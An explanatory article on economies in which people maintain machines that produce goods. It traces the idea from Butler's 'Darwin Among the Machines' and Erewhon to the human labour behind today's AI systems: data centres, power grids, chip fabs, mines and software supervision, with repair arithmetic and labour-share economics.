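# Economies in which people maintain machines and machines produce the goods

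## The idea that people tend machines and machines provide for people

In this kind of economy, people and machines divide the labour. Machines, including AI systems, make most of the material things that people use, such as food, clothing, electricity and vehicles, and people keep the machines running. This work, called *upkeep*, covers repair, part replacement, power supply, supervision and making spare parts, and a person who does it is a *maintainer*. Without upkeep, the machines would stop and people would lose most of their goods.

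Writers have played with this idea since the age of steam. It has become a practical matter because of the hope that people and AI systems will need each other, and that their relationship will therefore stay good for both. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) traces this hope through the statements of economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars. There is disagreement about whether the relationship would stay good for both once the machines become far more capable.

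### How it differs from owning tools and from full automation

Owning tools already involves some upkeep. A carpenter sharpens chisels and oils a saw but still makes the table. When people tend machines and machines provide for people, the machine makes the table and the person spends the day maintaining bearings and blades and clearing jammed conveyors. This arrangement also requires scale. A household with a power loom can return to a hand loom and make fewer shirts, but a country that gets its food and water by machine cannot return to hand methods, or not quickly enough.

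The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, distinguished two ways people and machines can share work. In the older one, a person supplies initiative and direction, and the machine extends the person's arm or eye. In the newer one, which Licklider saw in large computer-centred control systems, automation had replaced most of the people, and those who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". They mainly did work that engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider called such systems semi-automatic, meaning that their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. If people do upkeep only because engineers have not yet managed to automate it, later engineers will try again, which should worry anyone who hopes it will last as a human job.

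At the far extreme, machines do the upkeep too. People might live well on rents or gifts, but production would continue without their work. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, calls the limiting case self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep multiplying if every human died. Actual economies combine hand tools, partly automated factories and a few factories with almost no staff.

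### Butler's letter of 1863

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the thinking in Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to levers, clocks and steam engines. He traced machinery from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time, and remarked that it had developed far faster than plants and animals. He concluded that people were building their own successors and would in time become the inferior race.

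Butler expected people to stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people, and to be better off that way than in their present wild state. He argued that people on the whole treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines could be expected to treat people kindly for the same reason. Machines would need people to bring their young into the world, feed them, treat them when sick, and bury their dead or work the bodies up into new machines. Butler's wording is joking, but the list is a fair description of machine upkeep, covering manufacture, fuel, repair and scrapping. He added that if mankind died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Great Britain would be if every other animal there died and all foreign trade stopped.

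Butler's argument has a flaw that he partly sees. He writes that the reproduction of machines will always remain in human hands. A few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since "man's interest lies in that direction", and he notes that machinery already helps to make machinery. People are therefore working, for their own profit, to end the total dependence that gives machines a reason to treat them kindly.

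The horse is also an unfortunate comparison. As Mohseni points out, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Owners' reduced need for the animals was enough to cause this, even if they were no crueler than before.

Although Butler's letter offers reassurance, it ends with a call for war to the death against every machine. Butler adds that if readers think such a war is impossible, this only proves that their servitude has begun.

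### "The Book of the Machines"

Nine years later, Butler turned the letter into a longer and better argument in *Erewhon* (1872). A traveller visits a country that destroyed its machinery long ago and translates the treatise that set off the destruction. "The Book of the Machines" offers a mechanism that the letter lacked. It argues that animals improve because they struggle with one another and the weak die, but machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. People do well by encouraging good machines and destroying bad ones, and those who neglect this fall behind in the competition, live worse and perhaps die. Machines therefore "will only serve on condition of being served".

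The least fanciful part of Butler's case is that people have to maintain their machines. Competition is enough to force them to, even if the machines have no will of their own, because a mill owner who lets the boilers rust loses business to one who doesn't.

Butler also considers the objection that machines must remain servants, however clever they become, because they owe both their existence and their progress to human wants. People keep an engine because it is useful to them and scrap it when it stops being useful. The treatise replies that the servant becomes the master by small steps. It argues that although each engine had to be useful, people gradually came to rely on engines in general, until human life depended on machines as much as machines depended on people.

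*The Machines*, the last chapter of the treatise, gives a reason for thinking so. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would leave people worse off than before steam, as though their numbers had doubled overnight with no extra food.

The objector is right about any single engine, since a mill owner can scrap a bad boiler, but Butler's author is right that a country that feeds itself by steam cannot give up steam. This dependence is not enough to show that machines rule people. A diabetic cannot give up insulin, and nobody would call insulin the diabetic's master. Machines would rule only if something on their side could make use of people's dependence. A steam engine has nothing that can do this. Whether an AI system does is an open question, and a good part of the reason to reread the old argument.

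This chapter repeats the comfortable prospect of the 1863 letter almost word for word, including the horse and dog, but the author now attributes it to people he despises. They reason that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, that the change will come too slowly to hurt, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. They see no cause for anxiety so long as man "continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". The author has no real answer. He says he shrinks in horror from the thought that anything could surpass his race, and he demands the destruction of three hundred years of inventions. He never asks what happens to people who stop being profitable, which is the weak point in his opponents' case.

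One Erewhonian tries to defend the machines by taking the ordinary view of tools as far as it will go. He maintains that machines are limbs that people happen to keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. This description fits a spade better than it fits a factory that runs all night while a few people wait nearby for something to break. He also notices that the limbs are unequally shared and that only millionaires have them all, a point missing from the treatise.

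Butler's machine chapters are satire, not a forecast. When reviewers read them as mockery of Darwin, he denied it and said they were an example of the specious misuse of analogy, aimed at a different book. But the reasoning about competition and population does not depend on the analogy, and later writers took it up seriously.

### Plenty without leisure, and the bee's wages

In *Ouroboros*, the American journalist Garet Garrett (1926) explained this dependence in economic terms. He imagines a visitor from another planet who asks people what would happen if all the machines in the world vanished. They answer that half of them would die within a week. The visitor reasons that nearly everyone farmed before machines, while a hundred years later only half the population did, though that half was larger than the whole population had been before. The other half lived in cities and served machines,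 and would never have existed without them.

Garrett's figure of a week is rhetorical, and he gives no source for the figure of one half. His explanation is more convincing. Industrial workers grow no food and get it by trading factory goods, so when the factories stop, they lose their means of getting food.

Garrett is more pessimistic than Butler about what people get in return. Machines had brought silks, watches and motor cars within reach of people whose grandparents could not have imagined owning them, but they had not brought leisure. The industrial working day had fallen from ten or twelve hours to eight in the better places, yet Garrett still judged that a year of such days took far more effort than the worker's ancestors had put into farming. In his account, machines made labour more productive but did not much reduce it, because people had to tend the machines.

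In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan gave a more cheerful account of the exchange. He wrote that people fertilise the machine world as bees do plants, enabling it to evolve new forms, and receive wealth in return. The comparison appears in the chapter *The Gadget Lover*, which is otherwise about how tools numb the people who use them. McLuhan argues there that people have to serve a technology to use it at all, as a cowboy serves his horse or an executive his clock.

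McLuhan's comparison of people to bees adds wages to Butler's account and changes the job. Bees help flowers reproduce but don't repair them, so McLuhan's people mostly invent and buy machines, while Butler's also stoke and repair them. People could stop being needed for invention and repair at different times, because machines might learn to design their successors long before they can replace a pump, or the other way round.

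### Terms from biology and economics

McLuhan describes what biologists call *mutualism*, a relation between two populations that benefits both. For example, a bee feeds at an apple blossom and carries pollen to the next tree. Mutualism is *obligate* for a partner that cannot survive without the other. Licklider opens with the standard example. A fig tree cannot reproduce without a certain wasp, and the wasp, whose larvae feed inside the fig, cannot eat without the tree. He hoped for an equally close partnership between people and computers, with people setting the goals and computers doing the clerical part of thinking. He expected it to last only until machines outdid the human brain at most things, which he thought would probably happen eventually and might take "10 or 500" years.

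Obligate dependence can be one-sided, or stronger on one side. People lived for a very long time without machines, though in much smaller numbers, while machines have never lasted without people. If Butler and Garrett are right about population, the dependence is obligate for machines and for a large share of the people now alive, but not for the human species.

Biologists measure benefit by survival and reproduction, and on that measure a type of machine, such as a boiler, benefits when people build and repair more of it. Mohseni, who has AI systems in mind, uses payoffs instead and infers a system's preferences from what it reliably does, without making claims about its inner life. On either measure, a relation is mutualism only if each side does better than it would have done with no contact at all. A peaceful agreement may not meet this condition, because a weak party may accept terms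 that leave it worse off than if the two had never met when refusing would leave it even worse off. Mohseni concludes that mutual need cannot protect people permanently. In Mohseni's view, as AI grows more capable and depends on people less, the relation stays good for them only if the AI is sufficiently aligned, meaning that it gives enough weight to human welfare for its own sake.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) starts from the same biology but is more hopeful. It rejects the picture of AI as an obedient servant, familiar from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and proposes "conditional mutualism", in which people and AI systems supply one another's needs under institutions that keep the exchange two-way and reversible. In the paper's simulations, well-governed exchange settled into stable coexistence with almost no domination, while too little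 or too much governance led to domination, small benefits or stunted development. Because the equations already include governance as a stabilising term, the simulations show that the idea is internally consistent but are weak evidence of how real AI systems and governments would behave.

Economists call two inputs *complements* if more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a taxi firm with ten cars and one driver will pay well for a second driver. Two inputs are *substitutes* if one can replace the other, as a dishwasher replaces a person at the sink. Human maintenance complements machines as long as every new machine brings faults that only a person can fix. A robot that fixes those faults is a substitute for the maintainer, so the same job can go from complementing machines to being replaceable by them without any change in the work itself.

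Much of what needs tending in AI systems is the equipment that supplies *compute*, or computing capacity, measured in operations per second. A laptop that exports a film in half the time its predecessor took has roughly twice the compute. AI systems depend on chips, on the electricity and cooling the chips need, and on the factories that make them.

### What the arrangement leaves open

Butler's engines needed stokers, fitters and foundries. For AI systems, the questions are how much upkeep they need and how much of it only people can do. What maintainers earn depends on how hard they are to replace. The second taxi driver, for example, could be replaced if the firm bought self-driving cars. Informed people disagree widely about whether machines can take over the upkeep altogether. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this will happen soon, while the journalist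 Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen.

A person can tend a machine and still have very little say over how it is used. The engine driver in Butler's treatise can stop the train at any time, but he chooses to stop only where his employers have told him to, because they provide his food and warmth. Dependence may also deepen without anyone choosing it, as machines support larger populations and fewer people remember how to repair the machines. It is unclear how far this can go before people no longer have the choice to stop them.

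## The human work that keeps AI systems running

AI systems need upkeep in many more places than Butler's engines did, and most of the people who maintain them never see an AI system at work. A model runs on chips in a data centre, the data centre draws power from a grid, and the chips come from a few factories, which buy their equipment from even fewer firms. Mines, refineries and freight companies supply all of them. This chain is the *AI production stack*.

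In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped working in any major sector of the economy, its output would still fall by 100%. Tractors and harvesters have raised farm yields enormously, but without farmers they would sit idle in the fields. The 100% figure doesn't show how many people the machines need, because a plant with ten essential workers would stop if everyone left, just as a plant with ten thousand would.

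### Data centres

A data centre is a warehouse of computer servers with its own electrical and cooling equipment. Technicians install the servers, watch for faults and replace broken parts such as chips, fans and cables. Electricians maintain the transformers, batteries and backup generators, and mechanical technicians maintain the pumps and chillers that carry the heat away. According to CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers*, technicians work in shifts so that the buildings have staff around the clock.

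IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* describes a transformer that failed a test at a site run by the operator NTT in Thanksgiving week of 2022. Kurt Bogle, the regional director, had to find a replacement that week and arrange the swap with the site's managers without interrupting service. He was responsible for seven buildings around Chicago and Virginia and had a staff of about 150.

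Other sites employ more. Meta's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, discussed in Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and has created more than 300 operations jobs. The investment exceeds $2.5 billion, or about $8 million per permanent job. Construction takes far more people than upkeep. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel puts the workforce at the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at over 5,000. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts of data centres would take more than 400,000 people, although Patel expects larger projects to use labour more efficiently.

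Forecasts for the United States are surprisingly high next to these figures. *Data Center Boom Threatened by Critical Talent Shortage* summarises a staffing company's study that forecasts data centre employment will reach 650,000. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed, projected about 697,000 permanent jobs. The country has roughly 4,000 data centres and another 3,000 under construction or planned, so 650,000 jobs would mean an average of more than 90 at each. The staffing company's figure is probably high partly because it counts cybersecurity specialists and cloud engineers as data centre workers. Both organisations also have an interest in large numbers. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told CBS News that the long-term maintenance roles "aren't huge in volume".

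Hardware faults are routine in large AI training clusters, even when each part is fairly reliable. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that they had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. They attributed roughly 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and the engineers had to intervene heavily only three times. But a technician still has to remove a broken chip, because restarting the job does not repair it.

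Chips that never break also need replacing eventually. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a graphics chip lasts about five to seven years, so an operator who keeps the same number of chips running would have to replace 14% to 20% of them each year. How long an operator keeps a chip depends on the market as well as wear, because a newer chip may do so much more work per unit of electricity that the old one is no longer worth running.

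Data center operators are having trouble finding people to do this work. In the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, more than half of respondents had difficulty filling open jobs with qualified candidates. The share was 46% a year earlier, as Dubie reported for Network World, and 28% had lost employees to competing operators. Electrical specialists and junior operations staff were the hardest to find. TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* reports that, as of November 2026, employers had advertised half of the roles for more than 44 days and 39% for more than 90 days.

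These numbers come from employers, who measure scarcity at the wages they are willing to offer. But IT Brew's account suggests that higher wages alone would not fix the shortage quickly. Applied Digital, which built a large campus in the small town of Ellendale, North Dakota, hired up to 85% of its employees locally and trained them itself. It had to persuade the other 15%, the senior people, to move there from other firms. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, said "There's no training for experience", meaning that a company needs people who have already been through a data centre failure and fixed it. Many such people are close to retirement.

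### Power plants and the grid

The electricity grid needs the same kinds of trades, spread over a much larger area. Control room operators match electricity supply to demand, plant technicians service turbines, and line crews repair cables and pylons after storms. AI Impacts points out that data centres take their electricity from a grid whose power plants people run, and that the grid has countless parts that can break and that somebody has to make again.

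Patel estimates that power generation accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost, though the rest of the data centre is useless without electricity. Because this share is small, AI companies can afford to pay a good deal extra to keep the power on.

Electricians are in demand at both levels, and data centres compete for them with everyone else who needs wiring done. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how many skilled tradespeople the United States would need through 2030 under several scenarios for AI. In the low scenario, investment peaks in 2025 and then falls back, as it did after the dot-com boom. No such fall has happened so far, and TechRadar reports that the number of data centres under construction in North America rose 25% year on year in the first half of 2026.

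### Chip factories and the firms that equip them

A chip factory, or *fab*, builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months for delivery. ASML relies on Zeiss for its optics, and Zeiss relies on Schott for special glass, according to *Chapter 22* of The Machine Behind AI. Each of these companies has its own skilled workers, and a problem at Schott could cut off a fab's supply of new machines.

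In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee supposes that most routine tasks in a chip fab are already automated and that people remain mainly because machines sometimes need fixing. Someone with very specific knowledge has to be there on the night shift. Licklider described semi-automatic systems in which people remained for much the same reason.

Chip fabs are also short of technicians who can repair and maintain their equipment, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The article suggests that advanced AI could relieve the shortage by training people much faster. In that case, AI would at first increase the number of maintainers. The article also predicts that AI will take over or greatly speed up the engineers' desk work well before it can do the technicians' jobs, because those jobs are manual.

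### Could outsiders restart a chip factory from the manuals?

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to get the fabs running again, because so much of what the workers knew was *tacit knowledge*, know-how that isn't written in any manual. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings one particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them.

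AI Impacts makes a similar argument, noting that engineers pass this knowledge on through apprenticeship and experience and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. In *Silicon leash*, dnhkng gives the example of an expert who senses that something is wrong with a production run but can't explain why. The essay concludes that even a superintelligent AI would need human cooperation to get its chips for at least a decade.

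Nobody has run Lee's experiment, so "decades" and "at least a decade" are both guesses. The nearest evidence is the effort to bring chip production back to the United States, where Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, observes that the recurring complaint is a lack of people with the right training. Those projects have money, working suppliers and living experts to ask. Outsiders with only manuals would be much worse off, and their machines would break down while they learned, with nobody left at the equipment makers to send parts. But unlike the people who first developed the process, they would know that it works and would have the finished machines in front of them. They could probably restart a fab eventually, but they would have to rediscover a lot by trial and error, ruining wafers along the way.

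Cotra replies to Lee that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge before any such disaster, because it is profitable to automate what the Taiwanese worker does. Cotra adds that AI systems may become good enough at learning in general to do a new job badly at first and then work it out by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will push in this direction.

Which of them is right depends partly on why the knowledge is missing from the manuals. Some of it, such as machine settings, is missing only because nobody wrote it down, and a company could collect it by logging what its technicians do. Other knowledge is hard to put into words, and an AI would have to acquire it as people do, by handling the equipment and seeing what happens. Cotra's first reply works well for the settings, but for the rest she needs her second, which assumes abilities that AI systems would still have to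 demonstrate in a factory.

Data centres have the same problem as chip factories. John Ahlering, who has worked in data centres for close to 30 years, told IT Brew that moving equipment is one of the most dangerous parts of the job. He writes a hazard assessment before his team moves heavy equipment or even a simple cable, which puts some of his tacit knowledge in writing.

### Mines, refineries and transport

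People mine and refine the raw materials for AI hardware. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) puts data centres' needs at 75,000 tons of silicon a year. Data centres could come to account for 2% of world demand for copper and silicon and more than a tenth of demand for gallium, a metal that chipmakers use. China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. The semiconductor industry also needs very pure quartz, and *Chapter 22* traces 70% to 90% of the world's supply to two mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a district that Hurricane Helene hit in September 2024.

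The work ranges from operating giant machines to digging by hand. Neel, in *The Planetary Factory*, lists equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, debt-bonded miners who dig cobalt out of the hills of Kolwezi in the Congo, and rural migrants in the aluminium smelters of Yunnan and West Kalimantan. Neel complains that buyers see only the finished machine. A survey of data centre operators also leaves these workers out, since none of them work for one.

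Lorry drivers, ships' crews and dock workers connect all these places. Lee argues that distance alone keeps the number of people needed high. If the chip industry needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot, and a suitable person in Texas can't do it from there. Even if machines did 99% of each job, the remaining 1% would be scattered over so many sites that it would still take a lot of people.

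### Supervising the software

Maintaining AI systems includes supervising them, and at AI companies this involves a lot of checking. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that the company's AI research had not accelerated significantly end-to-end, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and people still checked every change before release.

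In the 88% figure, each code change counts once, whether an engineer corrected one line or spent two days redirecting an agent. DeepMind also found that people were still central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

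A company can go faster by using AI without needing its engineers any less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, but that developers still had to check it line by line. In her post on removing people from a sector, Cotra guesses that if AI agents had to do all AI research by themselves, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she would not be shocked to be wrong.

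Much of this work improves AI systems rather than keeping them running. Existing models would continue to answer questions for a month without any AI researchers, as long as somebody fixed the software when it crashed, but they would stop without grid operators. Cognitive upkeep in the narrow sense is therefore smaller than the 88% suggests, and the OpenAI figures for monitoring and serving are probably a better guide.

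### How many people altogether

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, but she says she does not know the number and gives no calculation. Lee agrees, having already suggested the same figure for a future society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people do only the manual work.

The size of the "AI population" is not much clearer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that a company like OpenAI has the hardware to run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers on tasks that AI can do, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. The number of maintainers and the number of AI workers are both too uncertain to give a meaningful ratio.

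The total also depends on definitions, so two careful researchers could reach very different numbers from the same data. Cotra asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems. This is different from assigning data centres 2% of the world's copper miners if they use 2% of its copper. Perhaps the other 98% of miners could die without affecting the systems, if the remaining 2% happened to be a complete workforce for a few good mines. If the survivors were scattered at random, perhaps no mine would have enough people to operate. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count the farmers who feed the miners.

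Cotra wants a detailed map of the stack that lists what people and robots do at each step, so that researchers can watch the number of essential people shrink. Parts of such a map exist. Globaia's *AI chain* covers 109 stages of the physical supply chain across 15 countries and 213 dependencies between them, and marks 32 chokepoints where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. It maps sites and materials, so it would help researchers decide where to count workers. *AI industrial takeoff* uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace what it takes to produce every commodity. Its aim is to calculate how fast an economy could grow after machines have replaced human labour, so it starts at the point where no essential people are left in Cotra's count. Researchers could combine similar tables with employment statistics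 to estimate how many people work in the stack now. This would be better than a guess, but it would count all the workers, including those the machines could do without.

### The arithmetic of repair

A national headcount is hard to get, but it is easy to calculate how the need for repair workers changes as machines multiply. Engineers describe how well a machine holds up by its *availability*, the share of time that it is in working order:

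Availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose 100,000 machines each fail 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. This is close to the rate at Meta, where 419 interruptions work out at about 0.17 per chip per year. If each repair takes two hours, availability is 99.995%, and about five machines are down at any moment. If the technician has to wait two weeks for a spare part, availability drops to 99.2%, and about 760 machines are down. The technician does the same amount of work in both cases. A shortage at a parts factory can therefore do more damage than a shortage of technicians, which is why Bogle was so anxious to find a transformer.

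A failure is more disruptive when machines work together on one job, because it can stop all of them. The 100,000 machines would have 20,000 failures a year, or one every 26 minutes. If a single training run used all of them and stopped for ten minutes at each failure, it would run only about 72% of the time. Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate the restart, even if a person replaces the broken part later.

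The number of people needed for repairs follows from a second formula:

Maintainers needed = machines × failures per year × hours per repair × share not automated / hours worked per year

If each maintainer works 1,800 hours a year, the example fleet needs about 22 people. The table shows what happens when the fleet grows tenfold and machines take over some of the repairs.

| Machines | Repairs automated | Maintainers needed |
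|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 222 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 2 |

If automation takes over 90% of repairs while the number of machines grows tenfold, the number of human maintainers stays the same. If the automated share then rises from 90% to 99% with no further growth in machines, nine in ten of those jobs disappear. Employment in maintenance could therefore stay level for years as automation advances, and then fall quickly.

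The formula leaves out some things that would keep the number of workers up. Filling a single post around the clock takes almost five people working 1,800 hours a year each, so one permanent post at each of the 4,000 American data centres would employ nearly 20,000 people, however few faults there were. Lee makes the same point about the mine in Chile. Operators could avoid this by leaving buildings unstaffed and sending a travelling crew when something breaks, if they accepted longer repair times. The formula also counts only repair, but supervision, planned replacement and making spare parts need people too. If technicians save time by swapping a whole server instead of mending it, some of the work moves to a factory.

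At DeepMind, the share of code changes that needed a person fell from 92.5% to about 88% between April and September. If the total rose by more than about 5% over those months, people worked on more changes than before, even though agents handled a larger share.

Demand for human maintainers grows as long as total repair hours grow faster than the human share of those hours falls. If the number of machines doubles every year and nothing else changes, automation must halve the human share every year to keep employment level. Ageing equipment and more complicated repairs increase demand, while sturdier machines and quicker part swaps reduce it. A collapse in AI investment would hit construction workers first, because existing machines would still need maintenance for as long as their owners found them worth running. If machines did all the repair work, including repairs to the repair robots,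 building more machines would create no jobs for maintainers.

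## What maintainers can earn and demand while they are needed

The number of maintainers and their pay can move in opposite directions. A company with a thousand idle servers and nobody to repair them will pay a great deal for one technician, even if machines have taken over most repairs. The pay depends on how easily something else could do the work and on whether technicians bargain separately or together.

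### Why the scarce input can take most of the income

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another. Suppose technicians' wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms cut the number of technicians per machine by about 5%, so technicians get a larger share of what the firms spend. If σ is 2, firms cut the number by about 20%, and technicians get a smaller share. If σ is 1, the higher wage and the cut in numbers offset each other, and the technicians' share stays the same.

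A small example shows how far this can go. Let M be the number of machines, L the amount of human upkeep and Y the output. If σ is 0.5 and machines start out with nine-tenths of the income, the standard formula is:

Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/L)

Labour's share of income is the second term, 0.1/L, divided by the sum of both terms. This assumes competition, so each unit of labour earns the output its employer would lose without it. In the table, human work stays at L = 1 while the number of machines grows.

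| Machines | Output | Labour share | Total pay | Total income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 8.4 | 0.8 |

With 100 machines, the maintainers get 92% of the income while doing no more work than they did with 10. Output can't exceed 10 unless people do more upkeep, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Going from 10 machines to 100 raises output by 3.9 but maintainers' pay by 5.6, so the owners' income falls.

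Owners would buy 100 machines only if each cost about 1/120 of the original price, because with that many, the return on each machine falls from 0.9 to less than 0.01. Maintainers get rich in this way only if machines keep getting cheaper while human upkeep stays hard to replace.

If σ is 2, the formula becomes Y = (0.9√M + 0.1√L)², and the labour share falls instead, from 10% to about 3% with 10 machines and about 1% with 100. But output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks, to 8.7 and then 82.8, so total pay still rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.9, nine times its original level.

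*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI. In its model, more AI lowers the labour share when σ is above 1, but lowers the wage only when σ is above about 3. People who worry about maintainers' living standards and people who worry about inequality could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same economy.

The supply of maintainers matters as much as σ. If the number of machines and the number of maintainers both grew tenfold, pay per person would go back to 0.1. AI could make this more likely by replacing office workers, some of whom will retrain as electricians or technicians. Beginners may therefore not stay scarce for long, though experienced people probably will.

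### What happened to workers' share in the United States

Machines have taken over most tasks in the American economy, but workers have kept more than half of the income. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain this with a model in which production requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.3), so the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output. Even if firms could do every task but one in unlimited amounts, total output would be no larger than the output of that one task.

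Half of all human work accounts for about a third of the economy. If AI did that half in unlimited amounts, total output would rise by less than a fifth under Jones and Tonetti's formula, because the other two-thirds of the economy would be no more productive than before.

The figures that they use for American private business since 1950 show how slowly the labour share has moved:

| Year | Tasks that machines do | Labour share |
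|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 65% |
| 1975 | 55% | 67% |
| 2000 | 72% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 58% |

When machines take over a task, income moves from workers to owners. Improvements in machines that already do a task make that task cheap, which moves income back towards the workers who do the remaining tasks. These two effects roughly balanced until about 2000.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. By 2023, workers would have received nearly all the income of private business, but the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, the growth that doesn't come from adding workers or equipment. By a rough calculation, the economy would have been less than half its actual size, so workers would have earned less from nearly all of it than they did from their actual 58%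 share. Freezing automation to protect maintainers' share of income could therefore make them poorer.

The historical estimates depend on a shaky step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". They had ChatGPT list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They conclude that machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and that the gap was at least 3 points in farming, carmaking, retail, software and computer manufacturing. If firms automated tasks at only half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap for private business drops to 0.1 points.

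The evidence on computers doesn't depend on ChatGPT. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computer equipment rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3%, even though computing power has grown vastly. Computers became so cheap that their owners' share shrank, as the owners' income did in the example with 100 machines.

The value of σ also has some independent support. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks should be lower still. But these estimates come from existing machines, so we can't infer from them how easily a future repair robot would replace a technician.

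Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the same reasoning to single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so software that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does the whole job. A data centre technician is currently more like the radiologist, because software does only part of the job.

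### How long people remain the weak link

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to simulate a future in which machines can take over research too, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. Workers' eventual share of income depends on the last few tasks. If machines end up doing everything, owners get all the income. If 3% of tasks always need a person, workers eventually get all of it. If the human tasks dwindle but never run out, owners get about 37%, close to their present share.

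Even if people permanently kept only 3% of tasks, they would earn nearly all income, because machines would do the other 97% almost for free and nearly all spending would go on the tasks that only people could do. But growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

The simulations use two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth, and the three possible futures look the same for the next 75 years. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones later presented a version of the faster simulation in which growth reaches 13%. Unless some tasks always need people, income in the faster simulation becomes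 infinite before 2060. This is not a literal forecast, since the model has no limits on land or energy, but it means that human scarcity could end within a working lifetime.

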